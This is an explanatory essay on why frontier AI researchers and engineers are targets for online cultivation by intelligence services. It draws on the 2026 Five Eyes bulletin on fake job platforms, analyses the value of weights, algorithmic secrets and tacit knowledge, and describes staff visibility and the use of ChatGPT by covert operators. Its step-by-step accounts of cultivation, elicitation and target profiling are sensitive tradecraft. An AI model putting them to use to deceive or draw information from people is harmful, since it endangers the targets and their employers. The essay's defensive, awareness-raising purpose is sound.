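# Why AI researchers and engineers are targets for online cultivation by intelligence services

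## What online cultivation is and how it proceeds

Online cultivation is the gradual building of a relationship over the internet with someone who holds information that another party wants. The cultivator may work for an intelligence service, a firm acting for one, or a business rival, and normally hides this. It can start with a job advertisement, an offer to pay for advice or a friendly message about shared work. Security agencies have mostly warned officials, soldiers and defence contractors about it. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and engineers are a newer worry, especially those at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Few of them hold state secrets, and most of what they know belongs to private companies, but states now compete over the technology they build.

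Cultivation, in the strict sense, is building a relationship with someone so that they will later share information or access. Elicitation is drawing out information in ordinary conversation without revealing why it is wanted. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines it as collecting information "without raising suspicion that specific facts are being sought". It can happen over a long acquaintance or in ten minutes with a stranger. Recruitment, in the intelligence sense, means getting a person to agree to supply information. Confusion between this and recruitment for a job is useful to an intelligence officer, as the methods below show.

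Older accounts place recruitment at the end of a long process. *Elicitation and Recruitment*, a pamphlet from the Defense Security Service, the Pentagon agency that then oversaw security at defence contractors, says recruitment follows "careful assessment and patient cultivation of the target". By the time the officer makes an offer, he is fairly confident of the answer, and the target probably senses that something is wrong. ClearanceJobs' *What a Declassified KGB Manual Reveals About Recruiting Americans* (2026) describes a similar Soviet practice, in which officers looked for people with useful access or future potential, got to know them, and watched them for a long time before asking for anything. In an older article published by the CIA, the handler first asks for something harmless, mainly to see how the target reacts, and gives a small gift in return, perhaps for the target's wife.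 Dinners then grow more lavish, and recruitment comes only in the fourth phase.

Online cultivation still starts with a harmless request, but it offers a fee instead of the dinners. It is also less safe to assume that the target half knows what is going on. In a case study accompanying the *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS), a candidate agrees to write an article on a benign topic for a bogus consultancy, and the questions slowly become more sensitive. By the time such people realise who they are dealing with, they have often shared things they would otherwise have kept back. They count as recruited because they agreed to supply information, even though they were given a false story.

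### Phishing, hiring and competitor research

Phishing uses a message to steal a password or install malicious software. It can succeed with one click, whereas cultivation depends on the target's continued willingness to talk. A British government security official, writing in techUK's *Think Before You Link* (2021), compared the two as forms of the same trick, in which one victim runs a malicious program and the other accepts a connection from a malicious profile. An approach can also cross from one to the other. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes a borderline case involving the consortium's own reporters. After they published an investigation into China's pursuit of dissidents abroad, a firm supposedly based in New York asked to consult them on the repression of the Uyghurs. The conversation moved to WhatsApp and looked like the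 start of a paid advisory relationship until the firm sent a link to a document on which it wanted "professional insights". The link resembled ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had earlier sent to activists and Taiwanese officials.

Cultivation can be hard to distinguish from ordinary hiring. blog.cyberwar.nl's *FBI web page and brochure on elicitation techniques (copied from FBI.gov)* (2015) preserves an FBI text that describes the "ruse interview", in which someone pretending to be a headhunter phones and asks about a person's experience, qualifications and recent projects. A real headhunter asks the same questions, and the candidate cannot check during the call whether the job exists or who will receive the answers.

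Lawful competitor research means learning about a rival from its publications, patents and job advertisements, and from people who are free to talk. But according to the same FBI brochure, many collectors of business intelligence train in elicitation, just as foreign intelligence officers do. In one of its examples, a speaker says her company's infrared sensors are accurate only 80% of the time at a certain distance, and asks whether the listener's are any better. Her question alone doesn't reveal her purpose. If both people are engineers who have been honest about where they work and are allowed to discuss the figure, this is shop talk. If the speaker lies about her employer to get a protected figure, US trade-secret law treats the misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring it. If she reports to a foreign intelligence service, she may be collecting information for it or testing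 whether the listener will talk.

### The stages in the June 2026 bulletin

The most detailed recent public account of the method is *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a short bulletin on how China's military intelligence services use online job platforms. The domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued it on 3 June 2026. It was the first joint bulletin of its kind, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*.

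In the process the agencies describe, intelligence officers or their affiliates first set up a cover consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm that hides who is behind it and claims to be based outside China. The firm advertises for foreign policy or defence analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. Recruiters then rank the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information.

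An interview may follow, always online. The interviewer conceals his identity and may begin asking about the candidate's government contacts or, if the candidate is serving in the military, about their role and unit. Next the candidate writes a trial report on a subject such as China's bilateral relations, defence in the Indo-Pacific or international trade. A competent freelancer could write it from public sources, and a genuine consultancy might ask for everything the candidate has done so far.

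When commissioning later reports, the recruiter says the client needs more privileged information. At some point the recruiter also moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging application, saying it is more "secure". These steps do not always happen in this order. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, in a passage that is not in the joint text, puts the move off the original platform much earlier, at the first opportunity after contact.

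Recruiters pay a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, and offer more for more sensitive material. They pay through third-party payment services, money transfer or cryptocurrency, often from the account of somebody the recruit has never met. In one of the offers ICIJ's reporters received, a firm promised $300 an article, plus "unlimited bonuses" for quality and client feedback, without specifying a topic.

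The Record notes that recruiters used to write to their targets on LinkedIn but now increasingly advertise jobs and wait for targets to apply. People who answer these advertisements make the first contact themselves, so they have not received an unsolicited approach. British guidance still describes the older method. City Security Magazine's *Think before you link* retells a disguised case in which a woman from an "international consulting firm" asked a man to connect, and their shared contacts reassured him. After a month of messages she suggested email, where she drew out details of his expertise. The older method looks likelier to be used on a specialist engineer, who has little reason to apply for work as a foreign policy analyst.

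### Whom the agencies name

The agencies' bulletin lists three groups at risk and does not mention AI or the people who work on it. The first group is security clearance holders, particularly specialists in defence, foreign affairs and intelligence. The second is military personnel, including those stationed in the Indo-Pacific. The third is people with indirect or peripheral access to government information, such as academics, journalists, freelance writers and think tank employees, "or anyone with links to defence, security, policy and economic sectors".

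AI staff are covered only by wording of this kind and by a phrase near the top, "anyone with access to classified or privileged information". A lab employee who advises ministers or works on a defence contract has the government access that the agencies describe. An engineer who trains models and has never dealt with a government is covered only if "privileged" information includes a company's trade secrets, and the agencies did not define the word. The trial reports cover political, military and commercial subjects, but no technical ones.

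National guidance is broader. The extra Canadian passage refers to people in sensitive positions in the "public, private and academic sectors", and to knowledge and technology of high strategic interest. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, includes people in industry and academia with access to "commercially sensitive technology or research". That description fits a frontier lab well, though it doesn't name one either.

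Both the joint bulletin and the British guidance also argue that information need not be classified to be useful to an intelligence service, which can combine unclassified details with more sensitive reporting to build a fuller picture. The NPSA calls such details "pieces of the jigsaw". If the agencies are right, this matters a good deal for AI, where very little is classified and a fact that seems trivial to the person who mentions it may fill a gap in someone else's knowledge.

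China rejects the whole account. A spokesperson for its embassy in London called the alleged espionage threat "entirely fabricated" and "malicious slander", according to Reuters' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026). A longer version of the statement, printed in The Record, accuses the Five Eyes of "unscrupulous espionage" around the world and urges "the UK side" to stop a "self-staged show". The Record attributed it to the Foreign Ministry, but the wording sounds more like the embassy, which China Daily credits. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, separately called the accusation "ironic", according to CGTN's *China points to irony behind Five Eyes' spy allegations* (2026). Western services do spy too, but that has no bearing on whether the job advertisements are genuine. In their bulletin, the agencies named no cover company and described no individual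 case. They wrote only that they had found people whose conduct led to prosecutions, lost jobs and revoked clearances.

### Who else might make an approach

Several states, not only China, try to obtain innovative technology through espionage, according to NZSIS's *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, though the service regards authoritarian states as a particular threat. The person who writes may not be an intelligence officer. The Canadian government refers to "collaborating proxies" who find and research targets, and the Defense Security Service's *Elicitation & Recruitment*, a companion to the pamphlet above, describes foreign services using defence industry representatives who do real business with American firms. An AI engineer could meet such a person as a customer or supplier. Business competitors also have reasons to ask for information, and the CPNI, the NPSA's predecessor,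 warned that criminals pose as recruiters too. NZSIS also lists open academic exchanges and commercial relationships as channels for espionage, and some of this collection requires no false identity. A recipient who correctly suspects a message may still not know which of these people sent it.

### The argument in six steps

The claim that AI staff are attractive targets for online cultivation depends on several separate claims, and very different kinds of evidence support them.

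- (a) AI staff hold valuable knowledge. Much AI research is public, so the value has to lie in what remains unpublished, including know-how that nobody has written down.
- (b) People are a practical route to that knowledge. An intelligence service could break into a network instead. In MI5's *How Spies Operate*, the agency observes that cyber espionage can cost less, is easier to deny, can yield immense volumes of data and needs no human agent. Cultivating an employee makes most sense where the knowledge is in no file, or where the employee can help someone reach the file.
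- (c) AI staff are easy to find. An outsider must be able to work out who knows what, cheaply and from a distance.
- (d) An approach looks ordinary. If AI staff seldom heard from strangers offering work or money, a hostile message would stand out.
- (e) Some of them can be moved, whether by money or by something else. Elicitation lowers this bar, since a person can give away information without ever deciding to.
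- (f) Intelligence services are in fact trying.

The first four concern whether an approach would be worth making, and the fifth whether it would work. The last is a matter of record and does not follow from the others. Intelligence services could put their effort elsewhere even if AI staff were valuable, visible and persuadable, or a service could pursue them energetically and learn little. The June 2026 bulletin, if accurate, is evidence that one country's services use the method against government and military staff. Extending it to AI labs takes a further inference, which has some older support. In 2022 The Security Institute's *The SyI Quarterly 11* carried a British statement that MI5 had seen more than 10,000 disguised approaches on professional networking sites, and that foreign spies were building relationships with people in government, academia and "high-tech business". The figure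 covers people across the UK, and how many of them worked in technology is unknown.

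## What AI staff know that others want

The kind of information determines whether AI staff know something worth having and whether talking to them is a practical way to get it. People at a frontier lab have or can access its model weights, algorithmic secrets, much tacit knowledge, its plans and schedules, and a working knowledge of their colleagues and internal systems. Some of this comes up in casual conversation, while other parts would take a conspiracy to steal.

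Labs evidently believe that some of what their staff know would help a rival. In autumn 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, used internal evidence to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have other reasons to redact material, and readers cannot verify the one Anthropic gave. Still, METR noted that some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

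### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief would get the model without that expense and could remove its safeguards.

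Model weights are very large files that nobody can pass on in conversation. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) treats stealing them as a problem of smuggling data out of a data centre. Staff who administer the systems that store the weights could help with that, and others could describe how those systems work. But to get the weights themselves, an intelligence service needs a successful intrusion or an insider who knowingly breaks the law, and breaking the law is much more to ask of someone than giving a paid opinion.

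Stealing a lab's model weights would probably put most thieves less than a year ahead of the open-weight models that anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at "only several months". The thief's lead would be longer if the lab had not yet released the stolen model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that theft "could erase potentially years of technological advantage", but that looks too long for most thieves.

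According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) described how, in April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos, a model that Anthropic was withholding from general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. They used the model, but the reports do not mention anyone copying its weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one security executive concluded China must have got in as well, but he was reasoning from how easily the group had managed it. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, since a victim might not notice one and would have reasons to keep quiet.

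### Algorithmic secrets

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes a model cheaper to train or more capable. It might be a change to the model's design, a way of choosing training data, or a recipe for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The researchers who developed the method and the colleagues who use it all know it, and one specialist could explain many such methods to another in a few minutes. An intelligence officer without a technical background might miss the useful part of the explanation, so he would probably need technical help with what to ask.

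Sometimes a single number is informative. Labs usually keep the amount of computation behind each model secret for competitive reasons. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure and that publishing it had a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). One such outsider had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for some of Anthropic's Opus models, an error that an employee with the right access could have corrected. The announcement led him to cut his estimate of their size by almost a third, he wrote in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

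The disclosure is also evidence that methods matter a great deal. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an accompanying article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan attributes the modest amounts of computation to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability tests. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from what Anthropic did after pretraining. The comparison is rough, because the test set-ups differed. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it believes it trains more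 efficiently than its competitors, whose data it cannot see.

An outside estimate supports this. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The training recipe stays the same within each family, so any difference in capability comes from extra computation. They attributed the remaining progress at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth each year.

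That figure is very uncertain. The central estimates for the three Llama families were fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assumed that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs, because they lacked the data to test this.

### What one secret could be worth

Suppose a lab plans a training run that will cost $1 billion, all of it for computation. If the lab learns of a method that halves the computation required, it saves $500 million.

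The saving can also be expressed as time. If ordinary progress cuts the computation needed sixfold each year, halving it takes *t* years, where 6ᵗ = 2. So *t* = ln 2 / ln 6, or about 0.39 years (4.6 months). The same method would save less time if the whole field improved faster. It would save 7.6 months at the threefold yearly gain given in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and 2.1 months at Ho and colleagues' upper figure of fiftyfold.

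These months count only progress in methods, but labs also keep buying more computers. A lab that used the secret and still spent the full $1 billion would train as though it had spent $2 billion. On Ho and colleagues' scale, this adds about 0.12 units of capability (their scaling factor of 0.168, multiplied by ln 2). The frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year, so by this measure the secret is worth about two and a half months. That is still a lot among the leading labs, which the same paper suggests are probably only a few months apart.

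These figures don't measure how long the secret would stay useful. A rival that never discovered the method would keep paying twice as much for every run until a better method replaced it.

To the largest companies, the money may matter less than the time. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so $500 million is about a twentieth of what it spent that quarter. A developer that cannot get enough chips at any price might be able to do the run only if it can halve the computation.

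A small developer might gain very little from a secret method, however. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods barely help, or even do harm, in small training runs and help much only in large ones. In his example, with invented numbers, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of four at 10²⁵. The value of a secret therefore depends partly on the recipient's computing power.

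### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people carry with them and find hard to write down, including what they tried without success. Researchers and engineers pick it up by running experiments, so each member of a team has only part of it.

Knowing which experiments failed is valuable because experiments are expensive. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes software progress as a process in which researchers supply ideas and computers test them. In one formula it uses, the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If a rival learned enough about another lab's failed experiments to skip half of its own tests, and this freed only computing power, its research would go about 37% faster, since 2^0.45 is roughly 1.37. If it also freed half of the researchers' time, progress would be twice as fast. A real leak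 would probably be less complete, but smaller savings would speed up research in the same way.

Tacit knowledge about what failed is easy to pass on. "We spent three months on that and it didn't help" is a single sentence, and it can seem harmless because it reveals nothing the lab uses. A feel for why a training run has gone wrong, or which odd result deserves a second look, is much harder to convey. People learn it by working alongside someone who has it.

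A good engineer's judgement should stay useful for years, probably longer than a list of failures will, because, as Davidson points out, an idea that had no effect in a small run may work in a larger one. Somebody who hears that an idea failed, but not at what scale, could abandon something that would have worked for them.

### Plans and schedules

Plans include release dates, the timing of the next large training run, and which customers will get a model early. Managers, communications staff, business partners and some contractors know these plans. A person can reveal one in a single sentence, but many plans lose most of their value on the day they are announced.

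The release of Anthropic's Mythos model gives an idea of how long advance knowledge of a launch stays useful. On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) described a leaked draft blog post in which Anthropic planned a cautious release, beginning with a small group of users. The company announced the model on 7 April, according to The Next Web, so anyone who learned of the plan from the leak had twelve days to use it. That could be long enough for a competitor to move its own launch. An intelligence service trying to follow another country's AI programme would care more about longer-range plans, such as where a company will build its data centres, which stay useful for longer.

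### Colleagues and internal systems

Almost everyone who works at a lab, or for one of its suppliers, knows something about how it runs, such as who works on what, who has access to a given system, who is unhappy, and what the internal tools are called. This is the easiest information to draw out in conversation because it hardly seems worth protecting. Much of it also stays accurate for longer, since teams and habits change more slowly than models.

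The people who got into Mythos relied on knowledge of this sort. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. The group guessed the model's location using information about the company's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a firm that supplies AI training work. Anthropic said there was no evidence that the access had affected its core systems. The reports do not mention an intelligence service, and the information came from a hack rather than a conversation. But an employee could have described the same practices to a friendly stranger without feeling that they had disclosed a secret.

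A cultivator can also use what one person says about colleagues to decide whom to approach next.

### Cheaper ways to get the same information

AI secrets age quickly, so an intelligence service might reasonably doubt that befriending an engineer is worth the effort. If open-weight developers can match a leading model within months, a service that spends a year cultivating someone for a single secret may end up with something anyone can download. This problem is less serious if the relationship lasts, because a source who stays at the lab keeps learning new things. What the source knows about the lab's people and systems also remains useful after the next model comes out.

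Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, needs no human source. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude's capabilities*. CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three companies for comment. If the accusation is right, they obtained a good deal of what makes Claude useful this way.

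Distillation copies how a model answers, but the outputs reveal little about how its developer trained it so cheaply or what the developer plans to do next. It also requires access to the model, and Anthropic initially limited Mythos to about 40 companies. Distillation is therefore a closer substitute for stealing weights than for cultivating a researcher. It may also be one reason other developers trail by only months. If so, the short gap is weaker evidence that they have learned the leading labs' methods.

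Hacking is a closer substitute. The advantages MI5 sees in cyber espionage apply to anything a lab keeps in a file, including many of its methods. The breach at Mercor may have exposed AI companies' training strategies and their criteria for selecting data, according to The Next Web (2026), although nobody at those companies had to disclose anything. Insiders can take files too. The United States prosecuted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, over files he copied.

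A human source is most useful when someone who broke into a lab's files would find too much material, or none. A team member can say which of many documents describes the method the lab really uses, or what everyone concluded after a discussion that nobody wrote up. This advantage may shrink. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, and AI systems usually leave a written record of their work. More of a lab's knowledge could then be in its files rather than only in its employees' heads.

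The obvious way to acquire a researcher's practical skill is to hire her, which is usually lawful. Her employer then has her judgement every working day, which no series of video calls could match. But hiring a senior researcher is expensive and hard to hide, and her knowledge of her old lab stops growing the day she leaves. A contact who stays at the lab cannot teach a distant team the craft, but he may be able to tell it whether an idea that failed in the team's small test run worked in a bigger one.

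## How publications, profiles and conferences make AI staff easy to find

An intelligence service that wants to learn whether an idea failed in a large training run first has to find someone who worked on that run. Such people are easier to find in AI than in many secret professions, because AI grew out of university computer science, where researchers sign their work and present it in public. Many still do after companies hire them.

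### What each trace reveals

A paper's author list shows who worked together and usually where, and its text shows what they were working on some months earlier. The contributor list in a company's technical report can be more precise about who did what. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, for example, grouped people by the part of the project they worked on, such as pretraining or reinforcement learning. Public code repositories record who changed which code and when, so they can reveal the speciality of an engineer who has never written a paper.

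Professional profiles add job titles, starting dates, past employers and contacts. Some of the people who keep a lab's computers running seldom appear on papers, and a profile may be their only public trace. Social media posts usually reveal more about the person than the work. The UK government's *National Security Vetting and Social Networking Sites* (2022), a notice for people with security clearance, warns that strangers can use a school, university or hobby as "a hook to get into your life". Staying off social media only partly helps because, as NPSA's *My Digital Footprint* (2015) points out, other people post about you too. A researcher with no accounts may still appear in a colleague's photograph of a team dinner.

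Talks show what interests a researcher, and the questions a speaker declines to answer sometimes reveal what the employer wants to keep confidential. Conference programmes list when and where each speaker will appear.

Outsiders also track AI labs' job adverts and staff moves. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a public data collection, includes a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise. Zeki, which keeps a database of AI talent, calculated that 25% of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). DeepMind did not comment on the figures.

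### Putting the facts together

In guidance that The Record quoted, the NPSA includes a person's "network of contacts", as well as what the person knows, among the "pieces of the jigsaw". An outsider can therefore learn something about a team from people who have disclosed nothing about it.

A hypothetical lab has a small team whose purpose it has not announced. Years ago, one member wrote a doctoral thesis on helping models handle very long documents. Another member's profile lists a previous job at a memory chip company. The lab is advertising for an engineer who can move data quickly between memory chips. None of these facts is secret, and each has other possible explanations.

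Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the team is building a model for very long documents, then learns three facts, each three times as likely if the guess is right as if it is wrong. The odds start at 1 to 9. Each fact triples them, to 3 to 9, 9 to 9 and then 27 to 9, so the probability rises from 10% to 25%, 50% and 75%.

The numbers are made up, and the calculation assumes that the three facts are independent. If the lab hired the second person because he is an old friend of the first, his arrival is much weaker evidence. Anyone who looks through enough profiles will also find some meaningless patterns. But 75% is enough to decide whom to talk to and what to ask, and one careless remark might remove the remaining doubt. The lab can do little about this, because the thesis was written before the team existed and the profile belongs to the employee.

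### Databases that rank scholars

Chinese institutions have used this kind of information for state talent recruitment, and one supplier has described how. The *Report of Smart Talent Development* (2021), by the Tsinghua University–Chinese Academy of Engineering Joint Research Center for Knowledge and Intelligence, promotes a recruitment system built on AMiner, a Tsinghua database with records of 130 million scholars and more than 230 million papers. The database includes over a million expert records checked by hand.

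The centre illustrates the system with an official, called only Li, who recruits senior specialists from overseas for a city's organisation department, the Communist Party office in charge of personnel. Li filters scholars by field, location, language and awards. When he marks someone as a target, the system collects news about that person and people close to them, including their spouse, teachers, students and colleagues. It also follows the target's movements and activities, and suggests opportunities for contact. Other functions estimate how likely someone is to leave their job and how hard they would be to recruit. The system can also search their social connections for an easier way to approach them.

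Li is an illustrative example, but the Tsinghua centre also describes an unnamed university's system as a real case, and says it tracks movements and suggests opportunities for contact in the same way. The centre consistently gives the purpose as hiring, which is lawful, and does not mention intelligence services as customers. A commercial headhunter would want many of the same functions, though probably not news about a candidate's spouse. The document is promotional, so it is better evidence of what the supplier offers than of how well the system works.

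Supermind, a later project in Shenzhen, seems to be larger. Newsweek described it as a state-funded platform, then under construction, that would cover 130 million scholars and 300 million papers and draw on the databases of Western publishers such as Springer and Elsevier. AMiner's university fund offered grants for it. An anonymous person with knowledge of the project put the investment at $280 million and said a user could ask for the five best experts in an area and then approach them all.

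Some of these details are supported only by that person's account. The centre running the platform listed eight priority areas, including quantum physics, synthetic biology and "brain-like intelligence". The list does not name the language models that frontier labs build. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Newsweek that some private American companies already sort open scientific information in a similar way. Western think tanks also study researchers through public records. MacroPolo (2019) built a database of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to estimate how many had studied in China, and MERICS's *Where China stands in the global race for talent* (2024) used decades of data from ORCID, a register of researchers.

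Rankings are of limited use for finding people inside labs. HKU Engineering (2025) announced that nine of its scholars were on the AMiner team's AI 2000 list. The list ranks people in 20 subfields by citations and academic impact over ten years, which favours established academics. An engineer who knows why a lab's last training run went wrong may have hardly any citations, and a contributor list or a profile would be a better way to find her.

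### AI tools for finding and assessing people

Somebody still has to read all this material and decide who is worth approaching, but language models could make that much less work. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research organisation RAND, expects AI to transform how intelligence officers find, assess and recruit sources. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, he imagines an officer giving a model someone's social media posts along with the agency's own reports. The model would then suggest what language to use, which topics to avoid and how to answer likely objections.

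Mulligan also worries that officers don't know enough about AI to recognise valuable information when they hear it, and wants all of them to have some basic training. A model that explains a technical paper in plain words could fill part of that gap. But Mulligan writes mainly about what American officers should do, and makes few claims about what any service does now. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a white paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, similarly urges US agencies to adopt AI for this work but recommends that a human make the final decision to recruit.

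*Operation "VAGue Focus"*, a case in OpenAI's June 2025 threat report, provides some evidence that people have used ChatGPT for online cultivation. OpenAI banned a small network of accounts whose users wrote in Chinese, mostly during business hours in mainland China. They posed as staff of a news outlet and a consultancy, among other fronts, and privately described these as cover for collecting intelligence. They used ChatGPT to write biographies for their invented personas and translate their messages into English. In one message they offered $2,000 an hour for an interview about American economic and financial policy, and in others they offered money for classified documents.

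In this case, AI made it easier to write to people, since the operators no longer needed a fluent English writer for each persona. The evidence that it helped them find people is weaker. The operators said in their own material that they used machine learning and automated data collection to identify influential voices on social media, but OpenAI could not verify this and thought some of the material resembled marketing. The operators' work was also not especially careful, as the English version of the consultancy's website still had Chinese characters in its menu.

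*New Report Shows How China Uses AI* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues that commercial AI tools can increase the speed, scale and possibly the success of such operations, and that these operators were probably contractors. OpenAI had too little evidence to judge whether the operators' private approaches worked. It could also see only what people did with its own models, so it could not see anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers.

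### Why conferences suit a first contact

Mulligan suggests that as AI makes persuasive messages easier to produce, it may become rational to trust any communication less if it is not in person. If he is right, meeting a researcher at a conference will become more useful to an intelligence service, because later messages can refer to a real conversation.

Conferences also make it less awkward to approach a stranger. At a poster session, researchers stand beside a summary of their work for an hour or two and answer questions from whoever walks up. Their badges usually show their name and employer. Companies come to recruit, so their staff expect to talk to people they don't know. The Information reported that at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026, OpenAI's booth was constantly surrounded by a line of young PhDs waiting to talk to the company.

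When a result is promising, any good researcher would ask, "Did you try it on a larger model?" The same question may be the most useful one for a competitor, or for an intelligence service with a technical adviser. The author has to decide on the spot how much to say, often while pleased that somebody has understood the work, and there is usually no written record of the answer.

Someone who questions a researcher at a conference rather than by message must travel, show their face and know enough to follow the reply. A professional intelligence officer might struggle to follow it, but a working scientist collecting information for a government would not. Such a scientist would also look like the other attendees, nearly all of whom have come for the reasons they give.

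### How much labs still publish

The AI field publishes far more than it used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 12,026 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024, up from 1,206 in 2014. One of the five did not take place in 2014, which slightly exaggerates the growth. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, even as other researchers engage more with industry-funded work. The number of industry-funded papers may still have risen, because the total has grown so fast.

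Frontier labs publish too, though there is no good recent count for all of them. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) analyses 180 publications and 424 web articles that OpenAI produced between 2015 and 2025. The paper uses this sample to study the company's language, so OpenAI may have published more.

The leading companies clearly reveal less about their main models than they used to. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the developers of several of the most resource-intensive systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. Stanford University (2025) noted that Meta issued no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came out late.

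*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of this fall may come from a change in who was scored, since the 2025 edition added four companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, that all landed in the bottom half. But among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025.

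Google DeepMind has also made it harder to publish research papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Fortune, describing the same report, added that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI now had to wait six months.

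These restrictions hide methods much better than they hide people. Withholding a technical report removes a contributor list, and delaying a paper makes it harder to tell what a group is doing now. But the researchers still have profiles, former co-authors and earlier papers. An unpublished method is also worth more to an outsider than one anyone can read. Publishing less could therefore make lab staff more attractive targets for cultivation while leaving most of them nearly as easy to find.

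### If almost everyone is visible

If almost everyone in AI has a public profile or a paper, visibility cannot explain why an intelligence service would approach one person in the field and ignore another. Showing that visibility affects this choice would require comparing the public information about AI staff who received hostile approaches with the public information about similar staff who did not, and there seems to be no public study of this kind.

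Visibility matters more when comparing AI with other sensitive work. The British government tells people with security clearance never to advertise it, but an AI engineer has good reason to advertise an equivalent job, since future employers and collaborators will look for it. A foreign service can therefore compile a partial staff list for a lab from its own offices, at little cost and without alerting anyone. Once it has thousands of names, it must choose among them. Access, a shared acquaintance or a willingness to reply might then matter more than how easy the person was to find.

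An intelligence service that advertises fake jobs, as in the Five Eyes bulletin, may not need to search for AI staff, though it helps if they are easy to find.

### The case for openness

Hiding staff would have drawbacks. Other scientists can check a result more easily when they can read the method and question the people who did the work. Researchers also want credit and the freedom to publish, and labs compete to hire them. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left DeepMind for Anthropic, recalled in *Career Update* (2025) that in 2018 Google Brain, which later merged into DeepMind, was "the best place to go to perform research in an open environment". He wrote that a lot had changed since.

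Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's tighter rules may have made it less appealing, since its staff losses grew at about the same time. But 60% of those who left went to Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which have all kept important details of their own models secret, so the moves don't fit this explanation especially well. Pay, colleagues or the work itself could explain many of them.

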